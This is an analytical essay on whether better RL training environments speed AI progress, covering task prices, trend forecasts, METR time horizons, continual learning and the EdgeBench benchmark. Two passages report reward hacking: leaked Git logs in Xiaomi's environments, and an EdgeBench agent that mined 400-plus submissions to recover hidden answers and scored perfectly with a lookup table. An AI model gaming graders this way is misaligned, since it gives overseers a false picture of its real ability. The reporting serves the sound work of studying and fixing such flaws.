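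Actual budgets are compatible with his ratio. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026. These figures are for different companies, and the $19 billion covers much more than RL. In August 2026, *本周AI项目推荐*, a Chinese round-up of AI start-ups (黄 [Huang], 2026), cited an estimate by the data vendor Handshake. It put spending on human data by several leading AI companies at close to $1 billion a year, which also covers more than environments.

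### Where poor tasks have held RL back

The argument so far assumes that many tasks are bad. *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) gives the coding tools of the time as an example. Developers had trained these tools mainly to write code that passed simple tests, which caused constant trouble for people working on complex software. An infrastructure engineer has to build systems that keep running when one part fails, resist attacks and cope with heavy use. A test that only checks whether a program gives the right output rewards none of this. Coding agents have improved a great deal since July 2025, so the complaint is weak evidence about current tools, but the explanation still makes sense.

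More recently, Xiaomi released the environments behind MiMo-V2.6. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) report in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that two thirds of them had leaks in their Git logs. Du and colleagues hid this kind of edit history so that their model couldn't cheat. CMLKevin and Sun have an interest in the result, since they are seeking support for a project to audit such environments, and a leak doesn't show how often the model used it. Even so, two thirds is a lot for a developer that had thousands of environments and was willing to publish them.

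Faulty graders can also punish good work. In one example that Mechanize gives new engineers, a model has to "push its work to the main branch when done". The model makes its own copy of the project and pushes the work to the copy's main branch, but the grader checks only the original and gives the model a zero. Another grader checks for a parameter name that the model had no way of knowing. In training, either mistake would make a good solution less likely next time. Mechanize's engineers spend more time on finding and fixing such problems than on any other part of making a task.

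There is some evidence that better environments have helped. Kourabi and Patel believe that access to environments from commercial vendors played a huge part in the improvement of the Chinese models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They also report that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of gains came from RL and other training after pretraining. Neither example separates the effect of task quality from the effect of the amount of compute. Better environments might also, as Greenblatt believes, help keep progress on its existing trend without speeding it up.

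### RL has no equivalent of the internet

According to Barber and Denain, the AI researcher Kevin Lu has argued that scaling up environments is one of the key challenges for continued AI progress. Labs had the whole internet for pretraining, but Kourabi and Patel point out that RL has no such collection yet, and people have to construct most tasks from scratch. A lab that adds compute without adding tasks has to repeat the ones it has, and Du and colleagues' run showed that a model learns less from repeated tasks as it improves.

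*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) estimates the size of the shortage. DeepSeek trained R1 on about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person spending five minutes on each would need about six years of non-stop work to solve them. Raising R1's RL compute a thousandfold, to roughly the compute used to pretrain a leading model, would require tasks that would take a person about 6,000 years, which the paper rounds to the order of 10,000. That is about as much human work as went into Windows Server 2008 or GTA V. The estimate assumes that labs keep R1's group size and number of passes through the tasks. They would need fewer tasks if they ran more rollouts on each one.

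In that essay, from June 2025, the founders hoped to fill the gap with "replication training". The model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to build one that behaves identically, so a grader can compare the two. The internet has plenty of software to copy. Two months later, they predicted that labs would move away from procedurally generated tasks and towards having experts spend months learning enough to craft individual tasks.

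A lab would struggle to pay the August essay's prices for the June essay's volume of tasks. If each task is a day's work for a person, 10,000 years of non-stop work is about 11 million tasks. At $2,400 each, they would cost $26 billion, more than OpenAI's projected research compute for 2026. If each task is a month's work, about 550,000 tasks would be enough, and they would cost $1.3 billion, which a large lab could afford. But a month-long task would presumably use much more compute, so by the founders' rule its price should be higher.

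Labs can also get many coding tasks cheaply. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that produced 21,336 working tasks from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Labs grade these tasks with the projects' own tests, so the tasks have the weakness that Besiroglu and colleagues complained about, but nobody has to write each one by hand. Lu's argument therefore seems stronger for office work and other areas where nobody has published millions of examples with tests.

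### Skills that people don't write down

Text on the internet mostly records what people produced. A finished program doesn't show which approaches its author tried and gave up, or how the author knew that something was about to break. Besiroglu and colleagues think the lack of this unwritten expert knowledge now limits AI progress, and that models have to acquire it by attempting tasks and seeing what happens, so they favour interactive software over fixed datasets.

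They support the claim that training material matters by comparing two older systems. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used more training compute than GPT-3 but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and write code. The comparison is a good argument for varied training, but it gives little support to the claim about learning by acting, because AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing and the more versatile GPT-3 learned from text.

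Pierre-Louis Vouteau makes a similar case. He heads OOAK, a Paris company that turns office records into training environments. He told Shao (2026), in *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*, that online content was a static account of what people had written, while companies hold records of what their staff were trying to do and how it turned out. An order for stock, for example, can lead to a record of whether the goods reached the warehouse, which gives a grader something to check. Vouteau has a commercial interest in this argument because he sells such data, but his example suggests that some of the missing knowledge is written down but isn't public.

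Shao suggests that labs may need fewer examples if models can apply what they learn from one task to related work. A model that has learned to trace one company's orders may not need to practise on those of fifty others. Fewer environments would then be worth buying, but each one that teaches a transferable skill would be worth more.

The argument also has a difficulty, because experts who can't put a skill into words will have trouble writing a grader for it. Besiroglu and colleagues concede that a simple scoring script can't determine whether a model would make an effective lawyer, and say that the environment would have to simulate the work faithfully, including whether the model's arguments win in court. Mechanize combines ordinary tests with a second model that follows a written marking scheme. The tests are reliable but require very precise instructions. The second model is more flexible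 but sometimes scores the same work differently.

According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, the founders also faulted the environments of 2025 for leaving out many features of real work, including internet access, collaboration between agents and realistic software. Labs have since closed part of this gap. *Cowork-Gym*, for example, includes a simulated colleague.

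### Whether the price forecast came true

The founders had forecast prices of a few thousand dollars per task by around August 2026. In January, the people who spoke to Barber and Denain mostly put prices at $200 to $2,000, with $20,000 possible but rare. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a November investigation of the data trade, reports prices in China of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $140 to $420) for an item based on real user behaviour. Complex work that runs across several tools can sell for about 10,000 yuan, or $1,400. These items are not always complete RL tasks with graders, and Chinese prices may be a poor guide to what American labs pay. Still, neither set of prices suggests that a typical task costs several thousand dollars.

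The forecast looks better for the most demanding tasks. At Mechanize, one engineer takes roughly a week to produce a task. The company's *Software Engineer* job advert offers a base salary of $350,000, or about $6,700 a week before bonuses and other costs. According to Barber and Denain, vendors can sell the same task to several labs, and exclusive deals cost about four to five times as much. Four labs paying $1,700 each would cover the engineer's salary for that week.

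This is close to what Greenblatt expected. He found it plausible that labs would pay such prices for some high-quality environments, but thought the founders had overstated average spending per environment by perhaps ten times or more. A tenth of $2,400 is $240, near the bottom of the January range. The true average may well be even lower, because it includes the thousands of tasks that labs generate automatically as well as the ones they buy at the quoted prices.

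Prices could still rise or fall. Mechanize already uses AI for part of the work and expects to automate more of it, but it also expects tasks to become complex enough to need whole teams of engineers.

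## The case that better environments only sustain the existing trend

Greenblatt agrees with Mechanize's founders that labs should spend much more on environments, but he doesn't expect the money to speed up AI progress. He wrote his September 2025 essay in reply to people who expected it to. They believed labs had scaled up RL compute on poor environments because good ones were hard to get quickly, so capabilities would jump once good ones arrived.

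Greenblatt thinks the existing trend already includes improvements in environments. He believes that better environments drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so labs need still better ones just to keep up the pace. More generally, he sees steady progress as the sum of many hard-won advances, without which it would have slowed. Many of these advances seem huge to the people working on them, and he writes that even a quarter of a year's progress does. A quarter's progress is about 3.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. This is roughly the gap between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro.

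Greenblatt's own forecast of a jump had recently failed. Early in 2025, he thought that a big increase in RL might raise the "50% time horizon" of AI models to eight hours by August. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines this horizon as the length of task (measured by how long a human expert takes) at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5, released that August, reached about 2 hours 17 minutes. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of the horizon at 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, but without any very large jumps.

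He doesn't rule out a jump. He counts perhaps two breakthroughs in about 20 years that massively broke the trend: deep learning at scale, starting with the image-recognition system AlexNet, and possibly the pretraining that began with GPT-1. Such breakthroughs come about once a decade, so without specific evidence in their favour, better environments are unlikely to be the next one.

The argument is hard to test because people can call almost any advance part of the trend after the fact. A fair test needs a trend specified before the results are known. The argument is also little help in deciding how a lab should divide its budget. Environments could be the best use of the next dollar even if overall progress stays on trend, because the trend depends on labs continuing to find good uses for their money.

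### What $1 billion would buy

Greenblatt put total spending in 2025 at around $30 billion for OpenAI and perhaps $6 billion for Anthropic. He thought a lab could reasonably spend 5% of its budget on environments, which would be $1.5 billion at OpenAI and $300 million at Anthropic. He used $1 billion as an illustration. The table adds the engineering time each price would buy at his rate of $100 an hour.

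| Price per environment | Number for $1 billion | Engineering time for each |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 million | 1 hour |
| $1,000 | 1 million | 10 hours |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | 100 hours |

Each row comes to 10 million hours of work, or about 5,000 engineers for a year. A lab can't hire and train that many people quickly. Greenblatt expected engineers to produce similar environments in batches, so each batch could receive far more attention than these hours suggest. Generating environments with AI would need fewer people, but labs would take time to learn to do it well. Either way, he expected better environments to drive part of AI progress over the next year or two, and perhaps for longer, but saw no reason for the gains to come very quickly.

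He also thought that learning how to make good environments might matter more than the growth in spending. Better know-how gets more out of both the environment budget and the training compute. But he expected this know-how to be less useful than other kinds of research progress for models several years later.

### Four reasons to expect a jump

Labs may have started to improve their environments only recently, in which case most of the gains are still to come. Greenblatt replies that the extra effort has to come from other work that was probably almost as useful. Labs have always moved people and money between areas, and the trend already reflects this. He accepts that progress would speed up if labs had so far gained little from good environments and if such environments were a much better investment than the alternatives, but he saw little public evidence that both were true.

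A commenter called Vladimir_Nesov suggested that labs might start doing RL well in 2026 or 2027. The estimate is based on how long other labs took to catch up with OpenAI's earlier chatbots, which was about a year and a half for Anthropic and more than two years for Google. These dates make the objection easier to test, though labs that learn at different speeds could also produce a smooth trend.

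A second possibility is that AIs will soon build good environments for themselves. Greenblatt expected AIs to help people build mediocre environments long before that, so any speed-up should come gradually. He guessed that a new class of environments takes engineers a few days to build, so a model would need to succeed on 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time. He thought reaching that level might take three years. Some readers of his essay on the Redwood Research blog thought he underestimated this possibility. One asked how sure he was that models were years away from writing most of the code for a project like GPT Plays Pokémon, in which a model plays the video game.

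In November 2026, METR reported that it had asked models to design new AI evaluations, which, like environments, need tasks and a way to score them. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This supports Greenblatt on whether AIs can do the whole job alone. It is weaker evidence about routine training tasks, which don't have to interest evaluation researchers.

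Others argued that labs were botching their training runs and would improve quickly once they stopped. Greenblatt agrees that labs botch runs but expects them to continue doing so. A lab gets only one or a few attempts at its largest scale, often on new machines, and by the time it has learned to train well at that scale, it is already moving to the next. He also doubts that fixing these mistakes could help more than quadrupling compute would, because a lab could train at a quarter of the scale until it had solved the problems. He equates a fourfold gain with about half a year of progress.

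The last argument concerned rumours of a breakthrough at OpenAI in verification, which here means grading work that a simple program can't check. OpenAI had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the answers are written proofs. Greenblatt guessed that the advance was real but amounted to less than a quarter of a year's progress in software engineering, where tests can already grade much of the work. Google DeepMind had done about as well at the Olympiad, probably without the same advance. But he thought better verification could help with things like clean, readable code.

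The gap that such a breakthrough might have closed remained in November 2026. Newsroom America reports that METR found models weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### On trend until mid-2026

Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. So reasoning models broke the trend, and by more than Greenblatt's phrase "somewhat above trend" suggests. They combined RL with much longer inference, so the break doesn't show what either would have done alone.

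Greenblatt's forecast should be tested against the trend that existed when he made it. A straight line through the six record scores from o1-mini to GPT-5, all set before his essay, rises by 14.0 points a year and reaches about 162 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 came out that month and scored 162.5, so his forecast was almost exactly right over those nine months.

Between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.2, however, the record rose by 11.5 points in five months, about twice the usual pace. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. Epoch AI's trend line reaches only 168 by then, so the model was about five months ahead of trend. The score is also just below the top of the 90% range projected for a new record, 164.5 to 174.1.

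This counts against the forecast, but one high score can't show whether progress has sped up or only jumped once. The five-month gap is within the half-year that Greenblatt thought a lab might gain by fixing botched runs. If progress returns to 14 points a year from the new level, he was wrong about a jump but right about the longer-term pace.

### What METR's task lengths add

METR's measurements suggest an earlier speed-up, but they are less precise. METR (2026) put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at 196 days. Cotra (2026) calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that, at that rate, the best time horizon would be a little under 20 hours at the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February, compared with about five hours for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier.

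If GPT-5's time horizon in August 2025 had kept doubling every 210 days, the historical rate, it would have reached about 4.2 hours by February 2026. At the 2025 rate of every 135 days, it would have reached about 5.8 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is well above both, but its 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours includes the 5.8-hour figure. The result is good evidence against a return to the historical pace, but weak evidence of anything faster than the 2025 pace.

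The uncertainty comes largely from a shortage of long tasks. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

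The same proportional increase in task length doesn't always reflect the same gain in ability, either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models since GPT-5 are well past this easy stretch, so it can't explain their recent gains.

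METR's latest update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, and gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot. That is close to the 2025 rate but much faster than the seven months METR found for 2019 to 2025, so whether progress has stayed on trend depends on which rate is used as the trend.

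AI looks less impressive on work inside the labs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Realistic environments should help most with this kind of messy work, so the slow growth fits Greenblatt's view better than it fits the idea of a jump. But it doesn't show how much slower the growth would have been with worse environments.

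### Why a faster pace wouldn't prove the case for environments

Even if progress has sped up, better environments are only one possible cause, because pretraining also grew. Greenblatt noted in August 2025 that several labs had completed training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

Inference compute also rose, and Epoch AI's index shows some of its effect. Five of the 13 record scores behind the 14-point trend belong to OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more inference compute per answer. The Pro version scored 0.3 points above the standard version for GPT-5, 1.8 points above for GPT-5.2, and 3.0 points above for GPT-5.5. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each score, but the last one equals about two and a half months of progress on the usual trend. Without its Pro version, GPT-5.5 would have been below the trend line instead of above it.

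AI's help with research may now matter more than either. METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data, concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts this finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The case for a faster pace relies partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate.

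METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Dividing METR's factor of 2 by 1.7 leaves about 1.2 for everything else, including larger training runs and better environments. Environments would then account for only a small share of the acceleration, unless much of AI's help consists of building them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

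Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the speed-up to AI progress becoming easier, for example through RL, rather than to more research effort. He thinks the effect of progress becoming easier is small if most of the acceleration comes from AI's help. A lab could measure directly how much environments contribute by training the same base model twice with equal RL compute, once on old environments and once on new ones, then comparing the results at equal inference compute.

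Greenblatt himself seems to have underestimated the role of AI in research. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In his 2025 essay, Greenblatt allowed that AIs building their own environments could make progress accelerate, through the same feedback as AIs doing AI research, but he didn't expect much effect on overall progress. He later debated this feedback on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had long been sceptical of runaway progress because he thought most current gains came from human expert data, and that a shortage of this data and limits on compute would slow AI down.

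## The case for learning from real work during use

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel argues that money can't fix part of this data shortage, because some of what a model needs to learn appears only when it does real work. AI labs are betting that training models on millions of gradable tasks in thousands of environments will teach them problem-solving skills that work everywhere else. Patel calls it an open question whether those skills will carry over that far, and he expects models to improve mainly by learning while people use them.

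Patel estimates that 30–50% of a lab's compute goes to inference, and that hardly any of this use helps improve the model. If models could learn from their work, the same compute would both serve customers and train the next version.

### Why clear grading isn't enough

The argument starts from computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software through the screen, as a person would. Models have improved at this much more slowly than at coding or mathematics, even though it is easy to check results such as whether the right item was ordered. Part of the reason is that pretraining data contains less high-quality visual material, and an hour of video takes up about as much context as a million tokens of text. But Patel thinks people underestimate how hard computer use is to practise. A thousand agents can work on identical copies of a code repository at once, but Amazon would block them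 if they all tried the same checkout.

A domain needs clear grading, but it must also be practical to make a great many attempts from the same starting point. Patel calls this second property "grindability". GRPO needs a group of attempts at each task, but a law firm can't argue the same case 64 times, with small changes each time, to find out which argument wins. Someone who starts a business or runs an election campaign may wait months or years for the result, and by then the market or the electorate has changed. Patel notes that learning without resets in a changing world is a known open problem in RL.

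People manage with so little evidence because they learn a lot from each experience. Patel estimates that models in training use examples only about a millionth as efficiently as humans do.

Some ideas take even longer to judge. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*, Patel and Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, discuss Évariste Galois, whose work on polynomial equations led to group theory. The academy rejected his papers at the time. By Sanderson's account, many people considered the idea over about a hundred years before mathematicians agreed it was good, so a grader based on expert opinion in Galois's day would have given him a zero. Patel still thought someone would probably find a way to train such abilities fairly soon, but not with current RL methods.

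Computer use is a weak example of work that simulations can't cover. Patel expects rapid progress once models can build accurate copies of programs such as Slack and Gmail, and projects like *Echoverse* and *CUA-Gym* already build such copies. Court cases and elections are better examples, but even a simulated courtroom only needs to be close enough to a real one for the skills learned in it to carry over.

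### Whether skills carry over from simulation

The sim-to-real gap is roboticists' term for the difference between a simulator and the real world. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) describes a case where the gap was small. The company Figure trained a model to walk using years' worth of simulated practice, collected in a few hours, and the model then worked on a real robot without changes. Training in simulation works less well for many other tasks. Lee thinks similar gaps help explain why AI is transforming programming and mathematics but not law, architecture or sales, and he doesn't expect massive disruption in other professions by 2028.

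The same worry came up in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, where Patel (2026) asked three researchers what the most likely technical reason would be if superintelligence hadn't transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models, described AI that is extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment, but a persistent gap between simulation and reality keeps it from doing anything else. Millidge thought this was unlikely because RL already produces skills that carry over in practice.

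John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, largely agreed with Millidge's answer but emphasized judgement more. Each new model catches up with people in some areas, but its weakest abilities, such as checking its own results, still slow the work. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times more productive.

The group also discussed why RL had worked better than the field expected a year earlier. According to *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese account of the conversation by 张 (Zhang), Millidge gave much of the credit to mid-training, a stage before RL in which the model trains on large amounts of synthetic reasoning. He thought mid-training took a model about 80% of the way to its final level, and RL then refined what was already there. If so, environments account for only part of the recent gains.

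Millidge also thought that RL benefits from how little information it gives the model. Imitation trains a model to match every token of an example, including the many that don't matter, while RL trains it only on whether the answer was right. Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative treats this limited feedback as a weakness. But RL may need a lot of compute for each thing the model learns and still teach it less irrelevant detail than imitation does.

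Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, added that the pass rate on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90%. If 50 tasks each make this jump at a different time, the average pass rate is 18.4% after ten jumps and 36.3% after 20, so the average looks like steady improvement. O'Neill also credited generalisation across task lengths.

Schulman's point about transfer bears most directly on Patel's argument. Models trained on tasks with checkable answers also got better at tasks that are harder to check, which nobody had good reason to expect. But Schulman added that this transfer is hard to predict, so a lab can't count on it for any particular kind of work. RL also seems to narrow what models produce. Schulman noted that RL-trained models reuse themes and character names in their fiction.

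Patel's evidence against strong transfer is weak. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model trained on short contexts may perform worse on long ones. Patel takes this to suggest that RL on short tasks doesn't necessarily prepare a model for long ones, and wonders how training on office tasks could then prepare it to build a business. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark. Amodei was talking about the amount of text a model handles, which is only one of the differences between office tasks and running a business.

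### Keeping what a model learns

A model can already learn a good deal during one session, because everything it has read and done stays in its context. Patel's optimistic opponents think this may be enough. New employees often need six months to become useful, and if a model could hold six months of work in its context, nobody would need to change its weights.

Memory is one obstacle, but Patel doesn't see it as the main one, because researchers already have several working ways to shrink the stored context. In Llama 3 70B, an open model, each token of context takes up 320 kilobytes, so a million tokens take about 320 gigabytes. Pretraining stores only about 0.075 bits in the weights for each token the model reads, roughly 35 million times less than a token takes up in context. Patel thinks people also learn by compressing experience, and that they would understand less if they remembered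 every detail.

Better notes and tools might be a cheaper solution. Patel complained that a model helping him with an essay starts making good suggestions after about four paragraphs, then loses its grasp of his style when the session ends. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz called this a "skill issue" and argued that people could put far more work into the tools than Patel had. Patel objects to this kind of proposal by comparing it to teaching the saxophone by letting a beginner try once, writing down what went wrong, and passing the notes to another beginner. A user's taste in prose is probably easier to write down than how to play the saxophone, so how much notes help will depend on the job.

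Some products already update their weights from use. Cursor's Tab feature, which suggests code edits, learns from more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective of predicting which edits users accept. 张 reports O'Neill's account of a similar loop for Cursor's Composer, in which Cursor tests a new version every five hours and replaces the old one only if the new one scores better on an internal benchmark. The difficulty Patel describes concerns lessons that apply to one company, such as who has to approve an order. One company's sessions may be enough for a person to learn from but far too few for ordinary training.

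The method Patel discusses most is on-policy self-distillation. A model that has worked on a project for a week acts as the teacher, and the same model without that week of context acts as the student. The student attempts the work, and training adjusts its weights to bring the probability it gives each token closer to the teacher's. This needs no grader and gives the student feedback on every token instead of one score per rollout. After the student makes a mistake, though, the rest of its attempt follows a path the teacher wouldn't have taken, so the later feedback is of little use. Patel mentions a possible fix in which the teacher rewrites the attempt from the mistake onwards.

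The method also depends on the teacher having learned the right things. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 a user might give a model a thumbs up or down after a week of work, and a thumbs up would trigger the update. But a user may approve a report without noticing its errors, so relying on user approval brings back part of the grading problem.

A more serious difficulty is that, in O'Neill's experience, both imitation and on-policy distillation lead to "catastrophic forgetting" after hundreds of small updates, as the model loses general abilities it learned earlier. RL changes the weights much less, so it preserves those abilities better but adds little new knowledge. Patel had hoped that self-distillation would disturb the model as little as RL does while teaching it more. Millidge saw a basic conflict between staying able to learn and keeping what the model has already learned, and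 said this is why developers eventually train a new base model. The three expected the gap between releases to shrink from about three months to weeks, days and then hours, at which point the problem would be solved.

In a more speculative idea that Patel calls dreaming, the model would use inference compute to build simulations of the work it sees, practise in them, and update its weights. EfficientZero did something similar with Atari games. After two hours of play on an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human novice, but it played dozens of simulated games for every step in the real one. Dreaming would build RL environments for one user, so it depends on good simulation as much as the labs' current approach does. Patel acknowledges that simulating the world is much harder than simulating a board game.

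By November 2026 Patel had become more confident that research would supply better ways to learn. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still describes models as narrow, saying GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do his video editing. But he thinks AI research has many measurable goals, including how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, so models could practise that research in the ordinary way. Any better learning method they found would then help in fields where practice is impossible.

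### What EdgeBench tests

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much current models improve within a single long run. The researchers, from ByteDance's AI research group Seed, ran agents for about 38,000 hours on 134 tasks. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task and up to 320. In the main experiment, five models each had three 12-hour runs at every task. The table gives average scores out of 100 after 12 hours for the strongest and weakest of the five.

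| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and machine learning | 39 | 48.5 | 30.0 |
| Software | 36 | 67.4 | 43.0 |
| Combinatorial optimisation | 19 | 36.5 | 21.5 |
| Professional knowledge work | 19 | 47.0 | 37.0 |
| Formal mathematics | 13 | 55.0 | 14.1 |
| Games and simulators | 8 | 39.3 | 16.9 |

The models differ by 41 points in formal mathematics but by only 10 in professional work. This would fit Lee's view that training has helped most where work is easy to simulate and check. However, the scoring differs between kinds of task, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable.

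The agents get feedback in two ways. In a fast inner loop, an agent works in its own sandbox, where it can run tests or simulations, look at the errors and revise its work any number of times. In a slower outer loop, it submits the work to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or a diagnosis. The agent may have to wait between submissions, but it can keep working while the judge runs the tests. The evaluation software also scores the work at fixed intervals without showing the agent the results, so the researchers can follow progress between submissions.

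One task was to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. A GPT-5.5 agent submitted 224 versions in 12 hours, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. Several hours in, the judge's separate scores for each part of the analysis showed that the biggest problem was the motion of the two black holes. The agent concentrated on that part, and its score for it rose from 64 to 89 within an hour. Over the whole run, its best total score rose from 42.8 to 67.0.

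Agents also found ways to exploit the feedback during the benchmark's development. In a task about predicting fluid flow, one agent submitted more than 400 times and used the reported errors to work out the hidden answers. It got a perfect score with a lookup table, while the best physics-based solution scored 0.165 out of 1. The researchers revised or removed the affected tasks, but a model that learns from customers' reactions could find similar shortcuts in ordinary work.

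### How scores rise with time

All five models kept improving throughout the 12 hours, but more and more slowly.

| Model | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored about as much in two hours as GPT-5.4 did in 12, so a better model can save a great deal of running time. Zhu and colleagues describe all five curves with one formula:

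S(t) = Smax ÷ (1 + (tmid ÷ t)^b)

S(t) is the average of the best scores so far after t hours. Smax is the performance ceiling, tmid is the time the model takes to reach half of it, and b sets how sharply the score rises around that point. Researchers have fitted similar curves to RL training.

As an illustration, a model with a ceiling of 60, a tmid of 3 hours and b = 1 scores 60 ÷ (1 + 3/12) = 48 after 12 hours. To show what each part does, the table compares this model with one that learns twice as fast and one with a lower ceiling.

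| Running time | Smax 60, tmid 3 hours | Smax 60, tmid 1.5 hours | Smax 50, tmid 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 30.0 | 40.0 | 25.0 |
| 12 hours | 48.0 | 53.3 | 40.0 |
| 24 hours | 53.3 | 56.5 | 44.4 |
| 48 hours | 56.5 | 58.2 | 47.1 |

Halving tmid has the same effect as doubling the running time. The faster model scores 53.3 after 12 hours, which takes the original model 24 hours. This holds for any value of b, because time enters the formula only through the ratio tmid ÷ t. Extra running time cannot fully make up for a lower ceiling. The model in the last column takes 72 hours to reach 48, which the original model reaches in 12, and it can never score above 50.

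This means that a developer who halves tmid through training can halve the length of a long run, which saves users half the cost every time. Training that raises Smax raises the limit on what inference can achieve, as Ord's critic argued RL might do. *EdgeBench* doesn't test how much RL it takes to change either number.

### What the fitted curve can and can't predict

The formula fits closely, with an R² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) of at least 0.997 for every model. Such a close fit is less surprising because the curve describes averages over 134 tasks, which are smooth. On a single task, an agent may be stuck for hours and then suddenly solve a large part of the problem, and the formula can't be used to predict when that will happen.

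Zhu and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and used it to predict the rest of the 12-hour run. The typical error was below one point. But the models gained only 2 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12, so this was a fairly easy test. The formula also fitted runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks.

Their explanation for the shape is that finished parts of a task help with unfinished ones. A program that runs makes debugging possible, and one proved lemma can help to prove another. If x is the share of the reachable score that an agent already has, they assume that

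rate of progress = b × x × (1 − x)

where the rate is measured per unit of log(t). Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little is left to gain. Time enters as a logarithm because they assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching the agent has to do. Solving this equation gives the formula for S(t).

This account is plausible, but the formula's close fit doesn't confirm it, because three other S-shaped curves based on different assumptions fit almost as well. The formula's typical error is 0.390 points, and theirs are between 0.398 and 0.404. Even a straight line against log(t) is off by only 0.717 points. The derivation also assumes that tasks have similar midpoints and learning speeds. The ceiling may move if much longer runs make new parts of a task reachable.

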